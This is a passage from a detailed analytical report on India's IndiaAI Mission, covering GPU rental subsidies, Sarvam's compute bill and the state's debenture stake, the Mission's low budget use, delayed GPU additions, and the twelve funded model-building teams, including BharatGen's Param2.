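An ordinary user whose application succeeds pays at least 60% of the L1 rate. Renting a server with eight H100s for a month, for example, costs ₹7.72 lakh (₹1,072.80 × 30 days × 24 hours). A start-up that gets the full 40% subsidy pays ₹4.63 lakh of that, plus its share of any storage it orders, and the Mission pays the other ₹3.09 lakh. The subsidy reaches users as a kind of coupon, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

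In June 2025 the news site Moneycontrol reported that companies training foundation models would get a larger subsidy. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* quotes Moneycontrol's unnamed source as saying that "foundational model efforts are being given 100% subsidy on compute". The 40% subsidy would still apply to other work, including inference and applications built on a finished model. If the report is right, a company could pay nothing for computing while training a model, then 60% of the bill when serving it to customers.

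Even a full subsidy covers only the GPUs. Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, told Inc42 that his company had also asked for ₹14.5 crore in cash to collect and clean training data, and that he had no letter confirming it. He expected to get the GPUs but was unsure about the money.

The figures published for Sarvam seem to contradict the report of a 100% subsidy. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025) describes the full subsidy but also lists Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore, which is 40.00%. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI* traces both figures to IndiaAI's website.

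A later government paper suggests the opposite. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), issued the day after the summit closed, says that Sarvam was selected "with financial and compute support amounting to ₹246.72 crore", which is the entire bill. PIB also places this support under the Innovation Centre, whose budget is separate from the one for computing power.

The government most likely covers the whole bill from two budgets. The computing budget would pay the same 40% that any user can get, which is the share IndiaAI's website listed, and the model-building budget would pay the other ₹148 crore. MeitY has not confirmed this, and PIB may have confused the project's cost with the support for it, since its background papers are imprecise with figures elsewhere. But PIB's total matches the figure from Moneycontrol's source, and the size of the state's expected stake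 in Sarvam also fits this explanation.

### How Sarvam's bill adds up

IndiaAI's calculator counts six months as 180 days of 24 hours, so Sarvam's grant of 4,096 H100s from Yotta comes to 17.69 million GPU-hours. At the six-month L1 rate of ₹139, the cost is:

4,096 × 180 × 24 × ₹139 = ₹245.96 crore

The published bill is ₹246.71 crore, or ₹139.43 per GPU-hour. (Dividing the same bill by half a calendar year, a slightly longer period, gives the ₹138 mentioned earlier.) The ₹75 lakh left over may be for storage, which IndiaAI charges separately. Sarvam's price was therefore the list price for a six-month rental, with no discount for renting more than 4,000 chips at once.

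The same six months would have cost about ₹745 crore at Tata Communications' list price for a six-month commitment, ₹421 per chip per hour. On paper, Sarvam gained more from the low L1 rate than from the subsidy, whether the subsidy was 40% or 100%. Yotta bore that discount by accepting ₹139 an hour for a chip it advertised at ₹428. It may not have given up much, though, because many of the Mission's chips stood idle and Yotta might not have found another customer for 4,096 H100s in 2025.

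Sarvam also missed a price cut, because the government selected the company a month before announcing the results of the second round of bidding. The six-month rate for an H100 has since fallen to ₹125.10 an hour. At that rate, the grant would have cost about ₹221 crore, ₹25 crore less.

### The state's stake in Sarvam

In return for the computing time, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures. These are debt that must convert into shares at a later date or event, so the company never repays it in cash. Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that the debentures would probably convert during Sarvam's current funding round and give the state 1–2% of the company. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the government had to get something of value in return for the Mission's support, even though the support was not a direct investment.

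The expected size of the holding helps to show how much support the government gave. PropNewsTime's *Sarvam secures fresh capital to deepen India's sovereign AI capabilities* gives Sarvam's value after the round as $1.5 billion, which is about ₹14,100 crore at the exchange rate in the same report. If the debentures convert at that valuation, the state's share depends on what they cover:

| What the debentures cover | Amount (₹ crore) | Share of Sarvam |
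|---|---|---|
| The listed 40% subsidy | 98.68 | 0.7% |
| The other 60% | 148.03 | 1.0% |
| The whole bill | 246.71 | 1.7% |

The reported 1–2% fits the second and third rows better than the first. This is only suggestive, because convertible debentures often turn into shares at a discount to the price new investors pay. At a 30% discount, even the listed subsidy would buy 1%. Free Press Journal itself describes the subsidy as covering up to 40% of GPU costs.

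If the debentures cover the full cost of the computing time, the government has in effect exchanged that time for shares in Sarvam at the market price. If they cover less, part of the support is a gift. Either way, a 1–2% holding lets the government profit if Sarvam grows in value but gives it almost no say in how the company is run.

No public record yet shows that the debentures have been converted into shares. In August 2026, veda.ng still listed the debenture contracts and any resulting shareholding as unverified.

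### Budgets and spending

The Mission has spent very little of its ₹10,371.92 crore. The best record of this spending is *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a review of MeitY's budget by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. India's financial year runs from April to March. The government sets a budget before the year begins, revises it during the year, and reports actual spending afterwards.

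| Financial year | MeitY asked for (₹ crore) | Budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026–27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

The Mission had spent ₹276 crore by the end of 2025, or 2.7% of its five-year total. Of its original annual budgets, which were later reduced, it spent 3.5% in the first year and 13% in the first nine months of the second. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), written for the Indian research institute PRS, puts use of the allocation since the launch at less than 50%. That estimate is generous because the paper's chart counts the revised ₹800 crore for 2025–26 as if MeitY had already spent it.

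The latest figure for cash received by IndiaAI is a little higher, at ₹400.94 crore in total by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the planned sum, according to a Rajya Sabha reply that veda.ng cites. If the two sets of accounts measure the same thing, about ₹125 crore arrived in the six weeks before the summit. Neither source divides the money among the Mission's seven parts, so neither shows how much was spent on GPUs.

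If the government had paid Sarvam's full ₹246.71 crore grant by December 2025, these accounts would leave only ₹10 crore of that year's spending for everything else, including other model-builders, fellowships and teaching labs. Part of the bill probably came due later, as Sarvam's six months ran until about January 2026. It is also possible that the government was paying only 40%.

MeitY told the committee that the Mission had spent its first phase setting up institutions, consulting interested groups and writing guidelines. It said work had "accelerated in recent months" and that the summit had also affected the timing of expenditure. This explains the first year reasonably well but is less convincing for the second, when the ministry had already approved cloud companies, opened the portal and chosen its first model-builders, and still asked for ₹2,000 crore.

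The committee questioned officials on 24 February 2026, four days after the summit ended. Its chairman, Nishikant Dubey, congratulated them on the event and asked them to explain the reduced budgets and poor use of funds. Members also asked why the promised 10,000 GPUs were late. A week earlier, Vaishnaw had announced that India had 38,000. The published minutes do not include the answer. MeitY's targets for 2025–26 still included setting up "Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 GPUs", and the ministry said only that it had met "many" of its targets.

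In its conclusions, the committee noted that 32% of the revised budget had been used and raised concerns about the development of a sovereign model. It listed expensive hardware, delays in global supply, and data centres' use of power and water as significant problems. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reported that the committee also criticised MeitY for failing to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money. For the Mission, the committee recommended only more consultation with academics, environmentalists and budget experts.

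MeitY's evidence suggests why persuasion was difficult. The finance ministry bases each budget partly on past spending, so a programme that underspends one year tends to get less the next. MeitY can ask for more during the year. But when the committee asked MeitY which schemes it was prioritising in 2026–27, the five it named included semiconductors, electronic components and cyber security, but not the IndiaAI Mission.

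Even if MeitY spends all ₹800 crore for 2025–26 and all ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, the total by March 2027 will be about ₹1,819 crore. It would then have to spend nearly ₹4,300 crore in each of the two remaining years to use up the original sum, more than four times the current budget. (FutureSkills, the training programme, has eight years of funding, which eases this slightly.)

Low use of the GPUs also keeps spending down, because the Mission subsidises only the hours that people use. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports 93.18 lakh GPU-hours. At the average L1 rate of ₹108 per GPU-hour, the 40% subsidy on those hours would come to about ₹40 crore, less than 1% of the Mission's computing budget. If users kept all 38,231 GPUs busy for a year at the same rate, the subsidy would cost about ₹1,450 crore, more than the entire Mission has been given for 2026–27.

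## The further 20,000 GPUs and what has followed

On 17 February 2026 Vaishnaw promised that the government would order 20,000 more GPUs within a week and have them in service within six months, by late August. In early November the official total was a little over 38,000, as it had been before the summit. By then MeitY was running a bidding round for 10,000 GPUs, on terms much more generous to the cloud companies. No published source makes clear whether those 10,000 are part of the 20,000.

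### What Vaishnaw promised

Accounts of the announcement differ on how many GPUs would be added and when. Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026) reported that all the chips would arrive within seven days. PIB and Digital India gave the timing as "in the coming weeks". Telecomlive's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* (2026) reported that more than 50,000 new GPUs would be added within six months, with 20,000 already on the way and a separate order for 40,000 to come.

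The best evidence for the further 20,000 GPUs is the minister's statement, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India to add 20000 GPUs in a week*: "In another one week, we will be placing orders for another 20,000 GPUs". He added that they would be deployed within the next six months. *India aims to build consensus to harness AI for public good* (2026) has the same quotation.

This wording also explains most of the other versions. Those that say "in a week" confuse the date of the order with the date of delivery. Deccan Chronicle's headline makes this mistake, although the quotation below it gives the correct timing. "In the coming weeks" fits the order but not the delivery. The only version left unexplained is Telecomlive's, which adds a further 40,000 GPUs. Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) mentions a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026,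 which may come from Telecomlive's figure, since 40,000 plus the existing 38,000 and the promised 20,000 makes 98,000.

Even six months was ambitious, because the first bidding round had taken almost a year from the invitation to the installation deadline. To keep to Vaishnaw's schedule, MeitY would have needed a nearly finished tender when he spoke.

### The count since February

Five weeks after the announcement, Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the GPU total was 38,231, Ommcom News (2026) reported. That figure had not changed since October 2025.

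After that, ministers mostly stopped giving a total. In July Vaishnaw assured industry leaders in Hyderabad that India would expand its computing capacity, but Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) gives no number or date. His reply to parliament later that month, as reported in *IndiaAI Mission*, gave the number of approved providers (15, one more than before) and the hours granted, but not the number of GPUs. The Press Information Bureau's *Government Highlights Digital India Initiatives for Strengthening Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a ministerial statement of 5 August, describes the computing programme without giving the number of GPUs. Digital India's website, last updated on 5 November, still lists "more than 38 thousand" GPUs. That passage may be older than the update, but the ministry would probably have changed it if it had 20,000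 new GPUs to report.

The press has reported two higher figures. Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) put 45,000 GPUs in its headline in June, and Outlook Respawn cites a figure of about 62,000 from *Analytics India Magazine*. Neither matches a total that ministers have given parliament. The larger figure covers a "broader IndiaAI Mission ecosystem", which presumably includes machines outside the portal. Outlook Respawn puts the portal's list at just over 38,000. The fifteenth provider may have added some GPUs, so the true total could be slightly above 38,231, but nothing suggests it is near 58,000.

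### The October bidding round

The officials who described the new round to Business Standard in October did not connect it with the February promise. The 10,000 GPUs are probably half of the 20,000, because the same officials were complaining of low uptake and had little reason to seek extra chips except to keep a public commitment. In that case, MeitY was still choosing suppliers nearly two months after the whole batch should have been running. If the 10,000 are separate, none of the 20,000 appear in the official count.

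Until now, the companies have borne the cost of idle GPUs. Under the new terms, the government will bear it. An official said the government will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply.

The official cited an AMD MI300X at ₹168 an hour as an example. The table shows what one such chip would cost in a year if users booked it all the time, and if they booked it 22% of the time, the share of committed GPUs in use in March 2026. It assumes that users continue to pay 60% of the price, which the officials did not confirm.

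| ₹ lakh per year | Old terms, 22% booked | New terms, 22% booked | Either terms, fully booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company receives | 3.2 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Users pay | 1.9 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| Government pays | 1.3 | 12.8 | 5.9 |

The two systems cost the government the same if the chips are fully used. At March's level of use, the new one costs about ten times as much, and the company earns its full price at either level. The government also takes on the risk that the chips will become outdated. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022 and has since moved on to Blackwell, so a chip installed in 2026 will probably be at least two generations old when the five years end.

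The guarantee may decide whether the companies can afford to buy the chips. In August 2026 the engineering group Larsen & Toubro (L&T) won a ₹10,000–15,000 crore order to build a facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in Chennai, according to The Pioneer's *L&T wins mega order for India's largest AI cluster* (2026). That is ₹1–1.5 crore per chip, including the network, storage and other equipment. At the Mission's twelve-month rate of ₹320 an hour, a B300 would bring in ₹1.4 crore over five years if rented continuously, but about ₹31 lakh if rented 22% of the time. Forrester's *India's AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test* describes Yotta as absorbing the "utilization risk" on more than 20,000 Blackwell chips, and few of the Mission's smaller suppliers could do the same. An official told Business Standard that the advance purchase would help the winning companies attract investors.

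It is less clear how the government would pay. Five years of 10,000 GPUs is 438 million GPU-hours. If all the chips were Intel's Gaudi 2, the official's other example, this would cost about ₹2,500 crore at ₹57 an hour. With MI300Xs it would cost about ₹7,360 crore, well above the ₹4,563 crore that the Mission planned to spend on computing power in total. Users' payments would recover some of this, but the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology puts the Mission's whole budget for 2026–27 at only ₹1,000 crore. MeitY either intends to buy only part of each chip's time or is counting on money that parliament has not yet approved.

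### Selling the spare capacity abroad

The government is also likely to encourage the Mission's suppliers to rent GPUs to customers worldwide at commercial rates, so that the suppliers stay profitable while Indian demand is low.

One official said the commercial rate has to be higher than the L1 rate because the government subsidises the L1 price. More precisely, L1 is the companies' own bid, and the subsidy comes off the user's bill afterwards. At the ₹428 an hour that Yotta listed for an H100 in 2025, one foreign customer would still bring in nearly as much as three Mission users at ₹153.

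Some suppliers already have foreign customers. Yadav (2026), in *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order*, reports that a developer of foundation models will rent GPUs from E2E for 36 months. E2E does not have to use any of the chips it offered to the Mission for this order, but the length of the contract shows the drawback of the policy. A chip rented to a foreign customer for three years earns money now but will not be available if Indian start-ups want it in 2028. The officials mentioned no rule that would reserve a share of the chips for start-ups.

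### A computer the state will own

The government has also ordered its own machine for the Shastri Park data centre of the National Informatics Centre, which runs the central government's computer systems. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* gives its speed as around 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second.

That number means little unless the precision of the calculations is also given. Weather models need numbers stored in 64 bits, while AI models work well with 16, 8 or even 4. A chip can do many more calculations per second with shorter numbers. Introl's *India's GPU Infrastructure Revolution*, for example, rates AIRAWAT at both 13.17 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) and 410 "AI petaflops", a 31-fold difference for the same machine.

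- **At 64 bits**, 1.1 exaflops would take about 21,600 H100s. Yotta's H100 cluster has a peak of 102.82 petaflops on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and the core count in its entry implies 2,016 GPUs.
- **At 16 bits**, a common choice for training, it would take about 1,100 H100s, since Nvidia rates each at roughly one petaflop.
- **At 4 bits**, which developers use mainly for inference, a single rack of 72 GB300 chips reaches about 1.1 exaflops by Nvidia's rating.

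The 64-bit reading is very unlikely. The 40 machines of India's National Supercomputing Mission have a combined 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). On the 64-bit reading, the computer ordered would be sixteen times as powerful as all of them together, and ministers would almost certainly have given it more than one line in a parliamentary reply. The order is therefore probably for between a few dozen and about a thousand modern chips, at most 3% of the onboarded pool.

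Unlike renting, owning the machine lets the government run confidential work without depending on a private company and keep using the machine for as long as it works. But the government also pays the full cost however little the machine is used. The October terms would make it do the same for the private pool, except that the companies would keep the chips after five years.

### Plans for a second Mission

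At the February briefing, Vaishnaw also said that a bigger IndiaAI Mission was being prepared, according to *India aims to build consensus to harness AI for public good*. Republic World reported that the next phase of the government's strategy would focus on design and research. Neither account gives a budget or a date, and no cabinet approval had been reported by early December 2026. The government's August statement to parliament described only the original programme.

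A larger programme could pay for the advance purchases in the October round, but the finance ministry may need persuading, as it halved MeitY's request for 2026–27.

### How big 38,000 GPUs is

The pool is large compared with earlier public machines for Indian researchers, such as AIRAWAT with its 320 GPUs, but modest compared with what private companies are now planning in India. Yotta alone intends to order 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Those 95,000 chips would be two and a half times the Mission's total. L&T's facility in Chennai has 10,000 GPUs for one American customer, Together AI, and that order is worth about as much as the Mission's five-year budget, or more.

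Electricity is another measure of size. NE Herald's *Yotta's Mega AI Power Play* describes a 60-megawatt data centre near Delhi that will hold 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or about 2.9 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 38,000 GPUs would need about 110 megawatts and 58,000 would need about 170 megawatts. L&T plans 250 megawatts for the first phase of its Chennai site.

The largest sites abroad have more GPUs than the whole Mission. In July 2025 Elon Musk said his company xAI was training its models on 230,000 GPUs in a single cluster in Memphis, about six times the Mission's 38,000 and four times the promised 58,000. xAI has since built a larger site.

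These comparisons overstate the Mission's computing power, because its GPUs are spread over 15 companies and cannot work as one machine. To train a model on many GPUs, developers give each GPU a different portion of the text. Each one calculates how the parameters should change, and the GPUs then combine their results before any can start the next step. For a model with 105 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the GPUs must exchange 210 gigabytes at every step. A single 400-gigabit link of the kind in Yotta's cluster carries this in about four seconds, and a cluster has many such links working in parallel. A 10-gigabit line between two companies' data centres would need almost three minutes. Over 100,000 steps, the GPUs would be idle for more than six months.

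The model is also too big for one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers have to split it across several chips. These chips exchange data many times within each step.

Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, but it controlled all the data centres and had very fast connections between them. The Mission's suppliers are competitors with different chips and separate networks.

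E2E has a ₹177 crore order from the Mission to supply Gnani with H100 and H200 GPUs for building a 14-billion-parameter voice model. The order specifies one InfiniBand network, a type of very fast link, joining all the chips, according to siliconindia's *E2E Networks Bags Rs 177 Crore GPU Allocation Order*.

The location of the other GPUs doesn't matter to a research group that needs one eight-GPU server or a start-up running a small model for its customers, but for a team training a large model, the size of the biggest available cluster matters far more than the national total. The largest block the Mission is known to have assigned is Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, less than 2% of the Memphis cluster. Yotta's 8,192 B200s would double that if the company installed them together and IndiaAI gave them to one team. Another 20,000 GPUs divided among 15 suppliers would bring the total to 58,000 but might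 not allow anyone to train a larger model than before.

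## The twelve model-building teams and BharatGen's models

At least six of the twelve teams that the IndiaAI Mission supports had launched a model by late 2026, though most of these models are smaller than the teams had planned. The largest known award went to BharatGen, a university consortium funded entirely by the state. BharatGen has published Param2, a language model with 17 billion parameters, and plans one with a trillion.

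### How the government chose the teams

IndiaAI opened its call for proposals on 30 January 2025. Applicants could propose a large language model, a small one, or a multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text. They submitted 506 proposals in three batches, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. Inc42's *Govt To 'Pause' Proposals For Building AI Foundational Models Post April 22* counted 67 in the first batch and 120 in the second, so the other 319 must have come in the third, which closed on 30 April. The Bridge Chronicle's *India AI Mission* reported that only 43 of the 506 were for large language models.

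The government approved four teams in April and May 2025 and eight more on 18 September (date from Upadhyay, 2025, *IndiaAI Names 8 Partners to Build Foundation AI Models*). About one in 42 proposals succeeded.

Janmabhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, reprinted the text of the call. A panel of experts from IndiaAI was to judge each team's record, technical approach, data, timetable, budget and plans for maintaining the model. The panel would also consider possible uses in fields such as farming and health, and compliance with Indian data-protection law. MeitY added that the models "must be trained on Indian datasets". The call did not specify how much of the data had to be Indian, how the criteria would be weighted, or what score a finished model should reach on any test.

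The panel took proposals in order of arrival, which let work start quickly but favoured teams that applied early. The government chose Sarvam on 26 April 2025, four days before the last batch closed, so the panel is unlikely to have compared it with most of the 506 proposals.

Developers keep the intellectual property in their models, and the government gets a perpetual licence to use them for public purposes. Abhishek Singh told applicants that developers would make money from the models but that "the government will retain full autonomy to use it for public good", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. A ministry could therefore use a supported model in a public service without paying a licence fee, but would still have to pay for the computers to run it.

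The licence does not give other users access to the models' weights, because the call did not require developers to publish them. Each team can decide whether a hospital or a small software company may download its model, and on what terms.

### What each team is building

The plans in the table come from a white paper that Jain and Thakur wrote for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser in early 2026. CSP-IISc (2026), a policy brief from the Indian Institute of Science, has almost the same list. "None known" means that no finished model from that team appears in the white paper's account of the summit or in the minister's July 2026 reply to parliament, though the team may have released one with little publicity.

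| Team | Planned model and use | Planned size (parameters) | Launches by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Language models for public services and other high-stakes work | 105 billion (at first 120 billion), plus 30 billion | Sarvam 30B and 105B, February |
| Soket AI | Open-source text model, Project EKA, for defence, health and education | 120 billion | None known under this name |
| Gnani AI | Voice model for live conversation | 14 billion | Inya VoiceOS (5 billion) and Vachana, February |
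| Gan AI | Text-to-speech model | 70 billion | None known under this name |
| Avataar AI | Talking avatars for farming, health and government | Up to 70 billion | Varya, a video model (14 billion), June |
| BharatGen | Text, speech and image models for public use | 2 billion to 1 trillion | Param2 (17 billion), February |
| Zenteiq | BrahmAI, for engineering and scientific computing | 8 to 80 billion | None; BrahmAI due early 2027 |
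| GenLoop | Yukti, Varta and Kavach: a base model, a chat model and a content filter | 2 billion each | None known |
| Intellihealth | Model that reads brain-wave (EEG) recordings to screen for neurological disorders | 20 billion | None known |
| Shodh AI | Model for discovering new materials | 7 billion | None known |
| Fractal Analytics | Reasoning model for science and medicine | Up to 70 billion | Vaidya 2.0, February |
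| Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab | Hindi and its dialects, first for education | 8 billion | Project Indus (8 billion), February |

The developer of Chariot-1 is presumably one of the first four teams under a new name. It is probably Soket or Gan AI, since Sarvam and Gnani still use their own names. Soket was also supposed to have a model ready for the summit, but the white paper, published after the summit, describes Soket's 120-billion-parameter model as still in development.

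Of the teams whose launched models have a published size, only Tech Mahindra reached the size it had planned. Gnani's first voice model is about a third of its target size, and Avataar's video model is a fifth of its planned upper limit. A smaller model is not necessarily worse, and some of the planned sizes look strange. Gan AI proposed a text-to-speech model more than a hundred times as large as BharatGen's Sooktam-2, whose 1.25-gigabyte file holds about 600 million parameters, assuming two bytes per parameter.

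At least five of the twelve teams are building general text models for Indian languages: Sarvam, Soket, BharatGen, GenLoop and Tech Mahindra. CSP-IISc warns that the teams need to share knowledge and avoid duplicating work. Some competition is useful when nobody knows which team will succeed, but each of the five has to find and clean much the same scarce text in languages such as Odia and Assamese. Soket has helped by publishing a collection of Indian-language training text on AIKosh.

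The specialised teams have less overlap. In Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026), Zenteiq's founder, Sashikumaar Ganesan, said that BrahmAI should speed up the design of products such as batteries. An engineer would describe ten possible designs, and the model would choose the necessary simulations, run them and compare the temperatures. His team of 33 is producing part of the training data through its own simulations and experiments. BrahmAI is one of the few projects with an obvious use for the Mission's 1,050 TPUs, since Zenteiq is building it for that type of chip.

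Fractal had Indian doctors annotate its medical model's conversations because medicine names and treatment protocols differ between countries, according to Suraj Amonkar, the company's chief AI officer. He said that health science is otherwise largely universal.

### Twelve teams and twenty proposals

In July 2026 Vaishnaw told parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. These proposals probably come from the same twelve teams, with some counted twice. Aryan reported in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* that the eight teams chosen in September 2025 would build both large models and small ones for particular sectors. If each of those eight has one proposal of each kind, and each of the first four has one for a large model, the total is 12 large and 8 small.

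Alternatively, the government may have picked eight new teams for small models in 2026 and loosely called the original twelve "large". This would explain why the twelve large models seem to include GenLoop's, which have only 2 billion parameters each. But the four developers that the minister named, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*, were all already on the list of twelve. The small models he described, for healthcare, languages and software agents, also match work that those teams had already announced.

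The stockbroker Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* adds that developers had publicly released five of the 20 models. The reply mentions two models from Sarvam and others from Gnani, BharatGen and Avataar, which would make five if BharatGen's models were counted as one.

### BharatGen and its two sources of public money

The Department of Science and Technology (DST), which is separate from MeitY, set up BharatGen in 2024 to build AI models "as a public good". DST's *Launch of BharatGen* lists the founding members as five Indian Institutes of Technology (Bombay, Madras, Kanpur, Hyderabad and Mandi), the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, and the Indian Institute of Management in Indore. IIT Bombay leads the consortium. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who headed its academic members at the launch, is the founding director, and Rishi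 Bal is chief executive.

BharatGen started with ₹235 crore from DST, which paid for staff, operations and some computing time. Bal gave this figure to Anzar and Shivam (2026), in *This Isn't Day One Of AI; It Is Hour One*, and said that MeitY had also provided GPUs. He called BharatGen a "fully government-funded" non-profit.

The second source is the IndiaAI Mission, which awarded BharatGen ₹988.6 crore in September 2025, according to Inc42. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build* calls this the programme's biggest grant. The grant is four times the bill for Sarvam's computing time and half of the Mission's planned budget for model-building.

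The government had not paid most of this award by the summit. IndiaAI had received only about ₹401 crore for all its work by 9 February 2026, so at least ₹588 crore of BharatGen's award was still to come. Param2 was therefore built mainly with the DST money and the GPUs, and is not a fair measure of the ₹988.6 crore award.

### Param-1

BharatGen's first language model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and works in Hindi and English. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained it from scratch on 512 Nvidia H100s in the first phase and 256 in the second.

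In the first phase, the model processed 3.48 trillion tokens of English and 1.52 trillion of Hindi. The English came mostly from public collections of filtered web pages, and the Hindi from scanned books, a government-funded translation project and cleaned web text. The team found that the model sometimes got facts wrong, so it trained the model on another 2 trillion tokens, half in each language, with an emphasis on encyclopedias, textbooks and translated sentence pairs. Hindi made up 36% of the text over the two phases. A third phase introduced longer documents.

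The paper also argues for designing the tokenizer around Indian languages. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. One built mainly from English text breaks Indian words into many small pieces. The table shows the average number of tokens per word that the team measured.

| Language | BharatGen's tokenizer | Nvidia's Nemotron-Mini | Meta's Llama | Alibaba's Qwen |
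|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Hindi | 1.43 | 1.77 | 2.65 | 4.66 |
| Tamil | 2.18 | 3.57 | 11.89 | 9.75 |
| Malayalam | 2.67 | 4.71 | 16.00 | 13.30 |
| Odia | 1.75 | 17.24 | 15.91 | 12.92 |

Models process text token by token, so a Malayalam sentence split into six times as many tokens takes roughly six times as much computation. It also takes up six times as much of the model's context, the amount of text the model can consider at once.

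Param-1 does not use BharatGen's tokenizer, although the paper's abstract presents it as one of the model's three guiding principles. According to the end of the comparison, the team trained Param-1 with Nvidia's Nemotron tokenizer. This matters little for a model of Hindi and English, but if BharatGen had kept the Nemotron-Mini tokenizer for a model that also covered Odia, each Odia word would have taken about ten times as many tokens as necessary.

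BharatGen then adapted Param-1 for farming, finance, law and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. It also built a 7-billion-parameter model covering English, Hindi and 14 other Indian languages, which it describes in *Param-1-7B-MoE Advancing Multilingual GenAI for India*.

### How Param2 works

BharatGen launched Param2 at the New Delhi summit. Its page on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, dates from 16 February 2026, the summit's opening day, according to PromptLayer's *Param2-17B-A2.4B-Thinking*. The model covers English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, including Hindi, Bengali, Bodo and Santali.

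Param2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The router sends the token to the six experts with the highest scores, and the layer combines their results. Two more experts process every token. BharatGen included them to hold what the languages have in common, so that the others can specialise.

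Param2 has 64 experts and 17 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion of those parameters for each token, according to BharatGen's *Param-2-17B*. It is nearly six times the size of Param-1 but needs slightly less calculation per token. The computer still has to hold all 17 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of them. They take up about 34 gigabytes, which fits easily on one H100.

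Param2 has a short context of 4,096 tokens. That would hold about 2,900 words of Hindi or 1,500 of Malayalam with BharatGen's own tokenizer, which has the same vocabulary size as Param2's. The limit covers the question, the answer and the reasoning Param2 writes out before answering, so a long court judgment would not fit. In its description of the model, BharatGen promised a version with a 128,000-token context "soon".

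### What BharatGen trained Param2 on

The training text came to 22.13 trillion tokens, three times as much as Param-1's. Adding BharatGen's two phases together gives this breakdown:

| Type of text | Tokens (trillion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 50% |
| Computer code | 4.3 | 19% |
| Mixed Indian languages | 2.5 | 11% |
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 5% |
| Instructions and sample answers | 1.1 | 5% |
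| Hindi | 1.0 | 5% |
| Worked reasoning | 0.6 | 3% |
| Technical text | 0.5 | 2% |

Indian languages make up about 16% of the training data, or somewhat more if the instruction and reasoning data include some. That is a much larger share than in most foreign models. But Param2 was trained on more computer code than text in all 22 Indian languages combined, which is hard to reconcile with the launch publicity. For example, Voice&Data's *BharatGen launches 17B AI model in 22 Indian languages* describes the model as "trained extensively on Indian datasets".

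The mixture makes technical sense because far more good text exists in English than in Dogri or Santali, and a model can carry over much of what it learns in one language to another. The code and mathematics also fill a gap left by Param-1, because BharatGen had deliberately removed both from that model's data.

The training took 24 days on H100s. BharatGen gives the total as "576 GPU hours", but 576 hours is just 24 days on the clock. Its energy estimate of 258,048 kilowatt-hours makes it possible to work out the number of chips. Over 576 hours, that is an average of 448 kilowatts. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and BharatGen added 25% for cooling and other overheads, so the cluster had 512 GPUs:

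448,000 ÷ (700 × 1.25) = 512

The run therefore took about 295,000 GPU-hours. At the Mission's full on-demand rate of ₹153 per GPU-hour, that would cost ₹4.5 crore, a very small part of BharatGen's funding. Most of the money must have gone to other things, such as staff, data, failed experiments and other models.

A second calculation shows that 24 days is believable. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token:

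6 × 2.4 billion × 22.13 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

For training to finish in 295,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have to perform about 300 trillion calculations a second. That is 30% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run.

### Licence, use and test results

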